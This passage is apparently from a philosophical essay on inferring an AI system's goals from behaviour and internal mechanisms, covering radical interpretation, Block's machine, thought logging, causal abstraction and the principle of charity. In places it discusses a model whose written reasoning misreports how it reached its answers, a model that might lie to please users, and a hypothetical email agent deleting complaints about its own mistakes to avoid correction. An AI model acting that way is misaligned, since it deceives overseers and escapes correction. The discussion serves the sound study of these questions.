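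|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | 30.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 58.3 | 1.4 |
| OPT-125M | 6 digits | 36.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 59.0 | 1.5 |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7 | 15.9 | 0.0 | 59.3 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.4 | 10.4 |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 | 33.6 | 8.2 |

Two of the six models got only about a third of the addition problems right from plain text at the lengths they had trained on, although the paper describes all six as near ceiling at those lengths. All six did far worse on longer numbers. These are small models, so the percentages don't show how well the largest current systems add.

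The last two columns show the effects of two remedies. For the three smallest models, the researchers replaced each written number with a numerical code and had a separate component produce the answer digit by digit. For the other three, they kept the ordinary text and added numerical information to it. Both remedies helped most just beyond the trained length, and much less a few digits beyond that.

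The third remedy marked which column each digit belongs to. It raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on numbers three or four digits too long from 0 to 34.2 percent, the best result for numbers of that length, even though it included no instructions for adding or carrying.

The researchers tried the other three on a different task, deciding whether all the numbers in a sequence are positive. They gave a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an explicit procedure in the prompt. They also trained small networks to write out each intermediate step, and tried a different scoring function inside the networks, intended to preserve more information from the whole sequence. The procedure helped on short and moderate sequences, and training on the steps extended the range of lengths the networks could handle, but accuracy still collapsed on long enough sequences.

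In a separate experiment, models received a complete rule for column addition and instructions to write down every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 percent of the sums right with five-digit numbers and 39 percent with 35-digit numbers. Its written steps often had little to do with its answers. When it added 55,900 and 40,560, it wrote a zero at every step, and its final line implied a total of 100,000, but it then gave the correct answer, 96,460. Of its 594 correct sums across all lengths, only 28 matched the result of its written steps.

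### A different rule or a mistake

Do the models that collapse follow a quus-like rule, or do they add and make mistakes? In the main tests, a trained model always gave the same answer to the same problem, so some function other than addition fits all its answers, right and wrong. In that sense, the model computes that function. But some function also fits all of Smith's answers, and it doesn't follow that he never makes mistakes.

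If Lucie-7B had a small, fixed chance of getting each digit wrong, its accuracy should have fallen only from 98.6 percent on problems with numbers of up to 30 digits to about 97 percent on problems with numbers one or two digits longer. It fell to 13.6 percent, so something besides the number of digits it could get wrong must change at the edge of the training range.

The failure on longer numbers could still come from something that interferes with addition. Barman and colleagues point out that longer numbers test the ability to represent a long number as well as the ability to add it. Someone who understands addition perfectly may lose her place in a column of forty digits. The success of the column markers suggests that the models have a similar difficulty. But the researchers trained a model with the markers rather than removing an obstacle from a model that could already add, and the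 model they trained may have learned a more general function.

A better test would leave the weights alone and change only how the problem appears, for example by spacing the digits or labeling the columns. If a model that had failed now gave correct sums, that would suggest that it adds but has trouble reading long numbers. The pattern of wrong answers would also be informative, though accuracy scores don't record it. A model that always ignores the thirty-first digit is computing a specific function other than addition, while one that gets most digits right and a few wrong at random seems to be adding badly.

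A system can make the same mistake regularly, so how it responds to correction also matters. If Smith counts out two heaps of 19 marbles, pushes them together and finds 38, he will probably say that he forgot to carry. This disposition to correct himself is a good reason to think that he meant addition. Someone who really meant adding without carrying would say that the marbles were irrelevant. A model that only completes sums may have no disposition to respond in either way. Its dispositions may then leave it indeterminate whether its wrong answers are errors by its own standard, although they are errors by the standard of the people who trained it to add.

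Similar tests can help distinguish an error from a different goal. If the CoinRun agent wants coins but is poor at noticing where they are, it should collect more of them when they are easier to see. If it runs past a large, bright coin directly beside its path, that explanation becomes less likely, though the agent may not recognize an unfamiliar kind of coin. But no such test can rule out the opposite hypothesis, that the agent wants to avoid the right-hand end and is very bad at doing so. Anyone who rejects that hypothesis needs a reason that doesn't come from the agent's dispositions.

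## Internal mechanisms as further evidence

An observer who knows all of the CoinRun agent's dispositions can still look inside it. She has a copy of its weights, and she can record every number the network computes as it plays. Lewis would let her use all of this, since he counted every physical fact about Karl as evidence.

Some of her findings will only add to what she knows about the agent's policy. The lack of a date on the game screen, for example, rules out the dated goal. But even if she knew the complete policy, she couldn't tell whether the agent wants the right-hand end or wants to avoid it and is very bad at doing so. To decide between these, she has to say what the numbers inside the network represent.

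### Block's machine

Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that two systems could behave alike in every possible situation even though only one is intelligent. He opposes the view that intelligence is just the disposition to reply sensibly to whatever someone says in conversation.

Suppose a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine for an hour. Only so much typing fits into an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though astronomically large. Block imagines programmers who list every conversation in which one party replies sensibly throughout. Each time the judge types a message, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything the two have typed so far, and types the next line. Nobody could build this machine, but the idea is coherent. Block thinks the machine has no intelligence of its own and only repeats the work of its programmers.

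Block doesn't require an intelligent system to work as people do. He thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent because they reasoned by quite different methods from ours. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, objects that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. This view requires finding a fault in the machine's conversation, but Block designed the machine so that an hour of conversation reveals none.

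Two chess programs provide a similar example for goals. One estimates how likely each move is to lead to a win and plays the best one. The other has a table that lists, for every position, the move the first program would make. They have the same policy, but the second contains no estimate of the chance of winning. Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate split, in which the planner produces the policy whatever reward function it receives, describes the table fairly well but the first program poorly. An engineer could make the first program lose on purpose by reversing one sign in its code, but to make the second lose she would have to rewrite almost the whole table.

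### Chalmers's thought log

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers treats the study of such mechanisms as a third version of radical interpretation. Davidson's interpreter starts from behavior and Lewis's from physical facts. In what Chalmers calls *computational interpretation*, the interpreter works out what a system believes and wants from its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs, history and relevant facts about its environment. Lewis admitted that nobody could really interpret Karl from complete physical knowledge, but researchers can come much closer to having the facts they need to interpret an AI system.

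Knowing which concepts are active in a system isn't enough to determine its goals. The concepts *kill* and *humans* could be active in a system that represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even knowing the complete proposition isn't enough, because a system that represents a war could believe that the war has happened or have it as a goal.

Chalmers therefore sets researchers the task of *thought logging*, which means building one system that lists another's attitudes as they change. In his example, a chess program's log records the goal of winning, then a credence (a degree of belief) of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. A complete log might be infinite, since anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or Tuesday, and so on. Researchers could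 limit the log to attitudes that are active at the time. A better log would also show which attitudes led to which others, and the mechanism behind each.

Some people doubt that a machine without a mind can believe or want anything. Chalmers suggests that they could instead speak of representations and goals in a broader sense, in which even a thermostat can represent a temperature of 60 degrees and aim at 70.

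### Information and use

To write the log, researchers need a theory of what gives an internal state its content. Chalmers finds two main ideas in existing theories. The first is that a state represents whatever it carries *information* about, meaning whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions. If a neuron fires when there is a cat in the picture and rarely otherwise, it probably represents cats. The second is that a state's content depends on its *use*, or what it makes the system do. If stimulating the neuron makes the system look for cats, that is also evidence that it represents cats. Chalmers reports that few people expect either idea to be sufficient alone. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and a state's use often fits several interpretations.

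Both ideas are difficult to apply to the CoinRun agent. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so a neuron that correlated with the coin also correlated with the end of the level. If only correlations during training matter, they don't determine whether the neuron represents the coin or the end of the level. If later correlations matter too, the observer can move the coin and see when the neuron fires. Even if it responds to coins, an agent can notice coins without wanting them, so she also has to find out what the neuron's activity is for. Chalmers mentions the principle that, roughly, a system desires an outcome when it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. This principle is sensible, but it allows the same trade-off between belief and desire that made it impossible to tell hopeful Karl from gloomy Karl.

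Current methods have had more success with beliefs than with goals. In one line of research, a network learned to play the board game Othello, and researchers trained a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the network's activations as input, to tell whether a given square held a black piece. When they changed the activations so that the probe's output switched from "black" to "white", the network made moves consistent with a white piece on that square. They could train the probe because they knew what was on the board. Training a similar probe for goals would require examples already labeled with the network's goals, but those goals are what researchers are trying to discover.

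Chalmers finds related gaps in other methods. Researchers have altered a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advises people to fly there to see it, but it doesn't mention the Eiffel Tower when completing a sentence about a tower in Rome. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for, but it isn't clear that they reveal attitudes. A feature that is active whenever a model flatters its user may reflect a habit of flattery rather than a goal. A model's written reasoning sometimes includes explicit goals, but it is often an inaccurate account of what produced the answer.

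### Ku's decision algorithm

June Ku has proposed a precise definition of what a brain believes and wants. It assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the brain, so it is a standard for judging practical methods, not a method anyone could carry out. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* outlines it. The main steps are these:

1. Specify the mathematical form of a decision algorithm, with states that represent such things as credences and preferences, and rules for how these states change and lead to decisions.
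2. Look for an *implementation function* f that translates each brain state into a state of the algorithm. Running the brain and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm. If B takes a brain state b to the next one, and A does the same for the algorithm, then f(B(b)) = A(f(b)).
3. Among the algorithms that pass this test, choose the one that best meets four further conditions. It should greatly compress the description of how the brain's states change, have coherent probabilities, choose effective means to its ends, and explain as much of the brain as possible.
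4. Give the algorithm's states content. The simplest sensory states refer to their own occurrence. Others get their content from logical and causal combinations of these, such as "the cause of this sensory state".

Ku then asks what the brain would value if it better satisfied its own standards for deciding what to value, and combines the answers for different people into a goal for an AI system.

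Step 2 makes this stricter than a search for the simplest explanation of a policy, because the algorithm has to match the brain's successive states as well as the behavior they lead to. In the chess example, the program that estimates its chances has states that correspond to those estimates, but the table doesn't.

But step 2 doesn't exclude translations that reverse Karl's desires. Suppose that Karl's brain stores a number for each option and always takes the option with the highest number. In one translation, the number is how much he wants the option, so he picks what he wants most. In another, it is how much he hates the option, so he picks what he hates most. Both match every change in the brain and compress it about equally well. Ku's definition rules out the second because it makes Karl choose terrible means to his ends. But that is a requirement of rationality, a form of the principle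 of charity, and doesn't come from anything inside Karl.

Gloomy Karl is harder to rule out. Suppose one quantity in Karl's brain behaves like a probability of rain and is currently 0.3, while others behave like utilities. Reading them directly gives hopeful Karl. Another translation multiplies the odds of rain by 3.5 and rescales the utilities to compensate. This gives gloomy Karl, who is just as coherent and rational. Compression counts only slightly against this translation, because it needs just a few extra numbers. Information gives a better reason to reject it. If it rains on three in ten of the days when the quantity is 0.3, the direct reading makes Karl's belief accurate. But this is a reason to prefer the direct reading only if we assume that his beliefs are mostly accurate.

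In *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, Ku describes the proposal as combining Chalmers's account of when a physical system implements a computation with Dennett's idea of explaining a system by attributing beliefs and desires to it. One commenter objects that a system's insides may not be enough to determine its goal. A simple thermostat contains a metal strip that bends with the temperature and opens or closes a switch. Nobody can tell whether it aims to warm the room or cool it without knowing whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Ku replies that the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states, and that a system represents outside things only if it reasons about the causes of those states. This answer is consistent, but it means rejecting the ordinary view that a thermostat's goal concerns the room.

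The same commenter asks for whom beliefs and desires are supposed to be a better explanation. A being that could calculate the path of every particle in Karl's brain could predict everything he does without mentioning beliefs or desires. Earlier in the exchange, Ku said that physical states count as real beliefs and desires if they play the right role. This makes it important to define exactly when a state plays a role, because on a loose enough definition any state can play any role.

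### Putnam's rock

In 1988 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that an ordinary rock implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves among a fixed number of states according to rules. Take a machine that alternates between states A and B. Over seven minutes, the rock goes through seven slightly different physical states, r₁ to r₇, as its particles move and its temperature changes. Now define:

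A = r₁ or r₃ or r₅ or r₇;

B = r₂ or r₄ or r₆.

Under this translation, the rock goes through the states A, B, A, B, A, B, A, just as the machine does. Under a different translation, the rock would implement a different machine over the same seven minutes.

Putnam's example concerns machines without inputs or outputs. If the translation must also respect inputs and outputs, the rock no longer implements most machines. But Putnam thought that anything with the right inputs and outputs would then implement the machine, so a claim about inner states would add almost nothing to a claim about behavior.

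Chalmers replied in 1996 that Putnam's translation covers only what the rock actually did, while a real implementation also has to make the right transitions from states it was never in. Putnam's definition doesn't guarantee that the rock would still have alternated between A and B if it had been slightly warmer at the start. Chalmers found that this requirement wasn't quite enough, since a rock that contained a reliable clock and a dial could meet it for any machine without inputs. He therefore also required a machine's state to have several components, each matching a separate part of the physical system. A rock is very unlikely to have parts that influence one another in the way the components of a complex program do.

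### Matching a network to any algorithm

Trained networks have many separate parts, and researchers can test what would happen if those parts were in different states. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that a problem like Putnam's still arises.

They examine *causal abstraction*, a method for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. An *alignment map* translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. One of their examples uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it answers with the other name.

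The researchers then perform an *interchange intervention*:

1. Run the network on the sentence about Juana and Kristi, and use the map to translate its activations.
2. Do the same for a sentence in which the person named first is the giver, such as "Tom and Ann found a coin. Tom gave it to".
3. Replace the part of the first translation that stands for the variable with the corresponding part of the second.
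4. Translate the result back into activations and let the network finish.

The algorithm now predicts "Kristi", because the variable's new value means that the first person is giving. The network's score is the percentage of such swaps after which its answer matches the algorithm's prediction. A high score appears to show that the network uses this variable, since changing the variable changes the answer as predicted.

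Sutter and colleagues prove that if the alignment map can be any reversible function within each layer, a map with a perfect score exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be counted off one by one, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
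- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network already performs the task correctly.

The proof depends on how much the map can compute. The activations in each layer identify the exact input, so the map can compute the value every variable in the algorithm should have for that input. After a swap, it can convert the new values into whatever activations produce the required answer. The map can therefore carry out the algorithm itself, much as Block's list supplies the machine's answers.

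The last assumption requires the algorithm to perform the task too, so it must give the same outputs as the network. The theorem therefore implies that a network that adds implements every method of adding that its layers have room for, but not that it also implements quus. Similarly, if two combinations of a planner and a reward function both produce the agent's policy and fit the network's layers, the network can be mapped to each, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem about policies also arises for the network's internal mechanisms.

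### Untrained language models

A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity on real networks. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learned to complete the sentences about giving. But with a complex map, the algorithm matched models of every size, and the score was 100 percent for models with random weights, which had learned nothing.

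This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. A model with random weights has no method of deciding who received the mango, so the map must have supplied one. A smaller experiment had a similar result. The task was to say whether two pairs of items were alike, meaning that the items matched in both pairs or in neither. The most complex maps scored over 80 percent on a network with random weights.

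The maps scored low when the names in the test sentences differed from those used in training, which suggests that they had learned about particular names and not about a general variable in the network. For the task with the pairs, the researchers also proposed an algorithm that copies the first item before working out the answer. Its score stayed at about 50 percent with every type of map, apparently because even the most complex one wasn't powerful enough.

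Training also reduced how complex the map had to be. The largest Pythia model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers scored nearly perfectly throughout, even before training began. Maps with one or two layers did so only later, and linear maps, the simplest type that did well, came close only once the model was fully trained. Their scores rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy.

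This seems to be the paper's most encouraging result for learning about goals from internal mechanisms. If a simple map fits a trained network but not a random one, training must have changed something relevant, and the map alone can't explain the fit. An observer could use the random network as a control and reject any map that fits both equally well. But several algorithms might pass this test, and she would still have to choose between them.

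### Which translations to allow

Many researchers allow only linear maps. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, these could rotate or reflect the space of activations but not bend it. A linear map can't contain a long list of special cases, so the theorem doesn't apply. But networks may not store everything in a linear form. Sutter and colleagues cite work that found days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers along a helix. They recommend linear maps where there is independent reason to think the relevant information is linear. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do so. They are inclined to treat the close match between linear maps and the model's accuracy as evidence for linear storage, but admit they can't justify this formally. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model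 itself, so even these maps may have learned part of the task.

Researchers could also require a map to work on cases unlike those used to train it. This would reject the maps that failed on new names. The test is good in practice, but it covers only a finite number of new cases.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that researchers should begin with behavior in varied circumstances, partly because internal probes can't easily separate similar attitudes. A lawyer may *accept* that her client is innocent, and plan her case accordingly, without believing it. A probe that detects "innocent" in her head might find the same thing whether she believes it or only accepts it. To tell the difference, we would change what is at stake, because her belief should depend only on the evidence, whereas what she accepts may change when she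 leaves the courtroom.

Friedman and Duede make a similar argument about desire. On one account they discuss, a system that desires something tends to act to bring it about, notice relevant information, and attend to reasons for having it. Researchers could look for some of these tendencies in a model's activations, but Friedman and Duede expect researchers will also need to see what the model does when its options change. They suggest varying the prompt, the available tools, the earlier conversation, and the model's training or standing instructions. They compare this to the study of flight, where nobody could learn what a feather is for by examining one without having seen birds fly.

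Friedman and Duede don't reject the study of mechanisms, and their approach handles some of Sutter and colleagues' results well. A Pythia model with random weights can't complete the sentences, so an observer who started with its behavior would see that it had no ability for an algorithm to explain. But observing more behavior wouldn't help her choose between two algorithms that always give the same outputs. To do that, she has to look inside the model, and what she finds depends on how she is allowed to translate its internal states.

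Internal facts therefore narrow the range of possible goals only if something limits the permissible translations. Without a limit, the chess program that estimates its chances of winning could count as estimating its chances of losing and choosing the move most likely to lose. Almost everyone would say this translation is contrived, as "grue" is. But we still need a reason why some translations are contrived and others aren't, and Lewis thought the naturalness of properties could provide one.

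## The principle of charity

On the contrived reading, the chess program wants to lose but keeps winning because it is wrong about nearly every move. We automatically reject readings like this of other people. The principle of charity turns this habit into a rule that an interpretation should make its subject largely rational, and its attitudes largely true or reasonable. These requirements are separate, since a rational person can have false beliefs, and someone who is right about the facts can still want terrible things. Philosophers have used "charity" to mean several rules, which exclude different rival interpretations.

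### Davidson, Grandy and Lewis

On the simplest version of Davidson's rule, an interpreter reads a speaker so that he is right, by her own standards, as often as possible. The American philosopher Richard Grandy gave a counterexample in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973). Paul has just arrived at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." He can see a man who is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only guest who really has a martini is a philosopher, but he is out of sight in the garden. An interpreter determined to make Paul right will decide that he is talking about the man in the garden. But Paul doesn't know this man is there. He obviously means the man in front of him, and has made a mistake that anyone might make.

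Grandy instead proposed a *principle of humanity*, under which an interpreter should take the subject's beliefs and desires to relate to one another and to the world much as her own do. She can apply this by asking what she would believe and want in his place, and she should expect him to be wrong where she would have been wrong. Davidson also allowed for errors that an interpreter can explain, so he and Grandy disagree less than Grandy's party example suggests.

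Lewis separates two questions that Davidson and Grandy treat as one: whether Karl's attitudes fit his actions (rationalization) and whether he ought to have those attitudes (charity). A man who leaves his umbrella at home because he thinks umbrellas cause rain satisfies rationalization but not charity. If he expects rain, hates getting wet and still leaves his umbrella at home for no reason, his attitudes are sensible, as charity requires, but his action doesn't fit them.

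The differences matter when Karl takes his umbrella to work. Suppose today's forecast gives a 30 percent chance of rain and the interpreter has read it.

| Description of Karl | What counts against it |
|---|---|
| He wants to get wet, knows that the umbrella will keep him dry, and always does what he wants least | Rationalization |
| He wants to get wet and thinks that umbrellas make people wet | Any version of charity about beliefs |
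| At every moment he wants only to do whatever he is doing | Lewis's charity and the principle of humanity, which both cover desires |
| He has read today's forecast and thinks the chance of rain is 60 percent | Any version of charity about beliefs |
| He has read an old forecast by mistake and thinks the chance of rain is 60 percent | Agreeing with him as often as possible, but not the principle of humanity |

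Rationalization alone rules out only one of these. The man who thinks umbrellas make people wet is doing what he should, given what he believes and wants.

Inferring probabilities from bets also requires charity about desires. We couldn't tell hopeful Karl from gloomy Karl by his bets, because gloomy Karl might value the same prize 3.5 times as much on a dry day as on a wet one. That preference is coherent, but we reject it because we can't see why anyone would care so much about the weather when collecting a prize. If the prize were a picnic, we wouldn't reject it. The assumption of state-independent utility, which lets an observer infer probabilities from bets, is therefore partly a judgment about what it is reasonable to want.

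### Charity as a condition of having beliefs

Charity might seem to be a rule of thumb that an interpreter could drop if people turned out to be foolish enough. Davidson denied this. "Charity is forced on us", he wrote in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), because without it there would be nothing to interpret. His argument, put together from several papers, is roughly this:

1. A belief has to be about something.
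2. What it is about depends on how it connects with other beliefs and with the things that usually cause it.
3. If most of those other beliefs were false or inconsistent, nothing would connect the belief with one subject rather than another.
4. So a creature whose beliefs were mostly false or inconsistent would have no beliefs at all.

Suppose Karl says "It's raining" but denies that rain is wet, that it falls, and that it has anything to do with clouds. At first we may think he has strange beliefs about rain. After enough of these denials, it is more plausible that he isn't talking about rain, or that he doesn't believe anything in particular.

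This seems right about belief, at least for the many dull truths that nobody bothers to state, but it is less convincing about desire. Davidson thought that an interpreter should try to find her subject not only "a believer of truths" but also "a lover of the good", again by the interpreter's own lights. A creature that never did anything to stay dry, even when this was easy, might not really want to stay dry. But it doesn't follow that what a creature wants must be good, since we can easily understand a man who wants to ruin his brother.

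What an interpreter could work out about a creature's beliefs and desires may also fall short of the truth. Interpretationists deny this, because they think having beliefs and desires consists in being well explained by an interpretation. Someone who takes beliefs to be inner states, with contents fixed by their causes, can hold that a creature has beliefs nobody will ever decipher.

### Evidence that people are irrational

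The philosopher Paul Thagard and the psychologist Richard Nisbett argued in *Rationality and Charity* (1983) that strong versions of the principle make it harder to understand people. Psychologists have found that people reason badly in predictable ways, and an interpreter who refuses to admit this has to explain the findings away.

In a famous example, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, who as a student was deeply concerned with discrimination, and asked people what she was probably doing now. Most judged it more likely that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. This can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A charitable interpreter will suggest that people took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. But when Tversky and Kahneman reworded the option as "a bank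 teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", more than half still made the mistake.

Thagard and Nisbett recommend a moderate principle, which allows judgments of irrationality when there is good empirical evidence for them. Davidson's argument is compatible with this, because people who get the Linda problem wrong still know what banks are, and we could not identify their mistake if they didn't. But if his argument is compatible with every bias psychologists have found, an interpreter can't use it to work out which of a person's actions are mistakes, and she needs to know this to separate a planner from a reward function.

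### Whether language models want anything

Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires to a language model if doing so explains what the model does. They don't need to find a particular state inside it first. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, judge such explanations by whether their predictions are accurate, easy to derive, and available in a wide range of circumstances that we can specify independently. The last standard excludes an apple's desire to reach the ground, because we can't say when the apple has this desire except by watching it fall. A woman's desire for coffee meets the standard, because we can predict that she won't want more after three cups and may want some again tomorrow.

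This is a good reply to the vacuity objection, because a utility function copied from an agent's behavior is like the apple's desire. The standards also exclude ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, even if it fooled someone for an hour. Lederman and Mahowald think describing ELIZA as a lookup table would predict its blunders better. That argument doesn't apply to Block's machine, which makes no blunders in an hour, so an interpretationist who looks only at behavior probably has to accept that the machine has beliefs.

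Suppose someone tells a language model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks about her. The model may add that she does research, holds office hours and reads French. An explanation in terms of training data and weights would be correct but almost unusable, whereas anyone can predict most of the model's answers by assuming it believes Lu is a historian of France. This can work even when the model makes things up. If it claims without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can still predict that it will say her office is in Cambridge. But Lederman and Mahowald say that interpretationists would deny that the model had any beliefs if it contradicted itself in every answer on every subject.

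These examples support beliefs better than desires, because the model isn't making an effort to get anything. Lederman and Mahowald argue separately for intentions. Language models can invent names, such as "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, and on the standard theory a speaker who introduces a name must intend it to refer to someone. One can avoid their conclusion by denying that the new name means anything. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this reply, but point out that the name at least appears meaningful.

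In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) look for desires in longer stretches of activity. They cite experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. An early ChatGPT model made more generous offers after it had played the responding role. More recent coding agents break a large task into parts, write and test programs, and change their plans when a test fails. A natural explanation is that they have beliefs about the code, a desire to satisfy the user and an intention to carry out the plan.

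Goldstein and Levinstein also give reasons for doubt. The user supplies the agent's goal, a new session usually starts with no memory of the last one, and training may produce only shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. They think the most serious problem is instability, since a slight change in wording can make a model behave very differently.

The point about users seems weak, because an employee can want to finish a report that she would never have thought of writing. Instability is harder to dismiss. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation may involve a different agent with its own desires. If so, we may learn little about one agent's desires by discovering another's. They also suggest that a model may have one steady goal, such as pleasing the user, and lie to achieve it. But an interpreter could defend almost any claim about the model's goal by treating the evidence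 against it as lies, so she would need independent evidence of what the model believes. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers offers a way to postpone the question of whether a system has genuine desires. He argues that we can understand the systems we talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, with each quasi-agent tied to the memory thread of a conversation. A system has a quasi-desire for something if a suitable scheme of interpretation lets us read its behavior as desiring it, whether or not the desire is genuine. Engineers can then ask what a model is likely to do without first settling whether it has a mind. This doesn't help them choose between rival goals, however. That choice depends on which schemes count as suitable, since a scheme without charity would give the chess program a quasi-desire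 to lose.

### A measure based on prediction

MacDermott and colleagues turn Dennett's version of interpretationism into a calculation. To measure how far a mouse's behavior is directed at cheese, they proceed as follows:

1. Choose a utility function, such as 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for not getting it.
2. For each average utility that a mouse could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. These policies represent every level of competence and assume as little else as possible.
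3. Find the one that best predicts what the mouse actually does, and compare its predictions with those of pure chance.

When there is only one decision, each policy in step 2 makes the probability of an act proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of the act).

If β is 0, the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it pursues the cheese more reliably. For the mouse that goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best β is the natural logarithm of 2. This gives the two directions weights of 2 and 1/2, and so probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for chance. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19.

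But β can also be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the maximum score of 0.69 for the same utility function as a mouse that always runs toward it. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and mention that one could multiply the score by −1 whenever a policy does worse than chance, which would add a form of rationalization. Without that change, a high score shows that the mouse's behavior depends on the cheese, but not whether the mouse wants it.

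The measure also depends on which utility functions we allow. Imagine a mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is. It gets the cheese half the time, so no utility function that depends only on getting the cheese predicts its movements better than chance, and its score is 0. If we also allow functions that reward movements, one that rewards going left predicts the mouse perfectly, and its score is 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring only goals about things other than the system's own actions, such as the state of the world. They say one could instead penalize complicated functions. A language model's actions are the words it produces, and they see little point in measuring how goal-directed it is toward its own text.

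Excluding actions from the utility function helps, but actions usually change the world. The mouse that always goes left also always ends up on the left, so a utility function that depends on its final position can still give it the maximum. Someone still has to decide whether a mouse could want to be on the left.

One of their experiments suggests another problem, which is that the goal that best predicts an agent's behavior can be narrower than the one its policy serves. They computed the best policies for an agent that has to cross a small grid, avoiding a cliff, to reach a goal area of one to four squares. As the area grew, the score for the true goal fell, because a larger area is easier to reach and success is weaker evidence of trying. They also trained a small neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behavior. The score for that function stayed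 high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked as if it wanted only those. A strict follower of Dennett could say that the narrower goal is the agent's real one, but that goal would give the wrong prediction if someone blocked the nearest squares.

### Rational pursuit and reasonable goals

MacDermott and colleagues' measure does not assess whether a goal is worth having. That seems right for AI systems, because charity about values is much riskier than charity about rationality.

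We have good reasons to expect other people to have familiar values. Karl was once a child, gets hungry and tired, and has lived among people who praised and blamed him for much the same things we were praised and blamed for. Lewis's principle of charity relies on this similarity, because it requires the interpreter to work out what Karl should want, given his life. Nobody knows what an AI system should want after being trained on a large part of the internet and then rewarded for solving programming problems. An interpreter who asks what she would want in its place will answer as a human being. And if she is trying to find out whether the system has harmful goals, she can't adopt a rule that favors harmless ones, because the rule would make her more confident without giving her any evidence.

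Suppose an AI system that manages a company's email deletes several complaints about its own mistakes. It may have been trying to keep the inbox tidy and misjudged how important the complaints were, or it may have been trying to avoid correction. Ordinary kindness favors the first explanation, which attributes a better goal to the system but worse performance. Charity about rationality favors the second, in which the deletions serve the system's goal. The company can test these explanations by checking how the system treats other messages. If it also deletes important messages unrelated to its mistakes, it is probably bad at sorting email. If it sorts everything else correctly, incompetence is an unlikely explanation for the deletions.

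Charity about rationality can also mislead, by making a mistake look deliberate. Taken strictly, it implies that the language model that picked up useless keys must have had keys as a goal. Thagard and Nisbett's moderate principle is a better guide here because it lets an observer call something a mistake when there is evidence of how the mistake arises.

We need some limits on what a system may want, because without them we could again say that Karl wants only to do what he is doing. But those limits don't have to favor good goals. The principle of humanity comes closer to what we need, because revenge and cruelty are as intelligible as kindness. It still favors goals that humans could imagine having, and an AI system's goals may not be among them.

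### Alien content

In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever explore this possibility for meanings. They imagine a community where lives are getting shorter and nobody knows why. People give an AI system medical records, weather reports, court rulings and traffic data. It identifies a cause, and points to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. It may have found a disease that has no name yet, or something that doesn't fit any of our categories, so that no phrase in our language expresses it.

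A follower of Davidson might reply that an interpreter can always find some translation. Cappelen and Dever doubt this. She might see that the system was sorting things intelligently and still find that none of her categories sorted them in the same way. Her method also presupposes a subject with beliefs and desires, or at least rational actions, and they thought that the AI systems of the time probably had nothing like desires. (They were writing about GPT-3. Goldstein and Levinstein report that by 2025 the two were arguing that language models do have beliefs and desires.)

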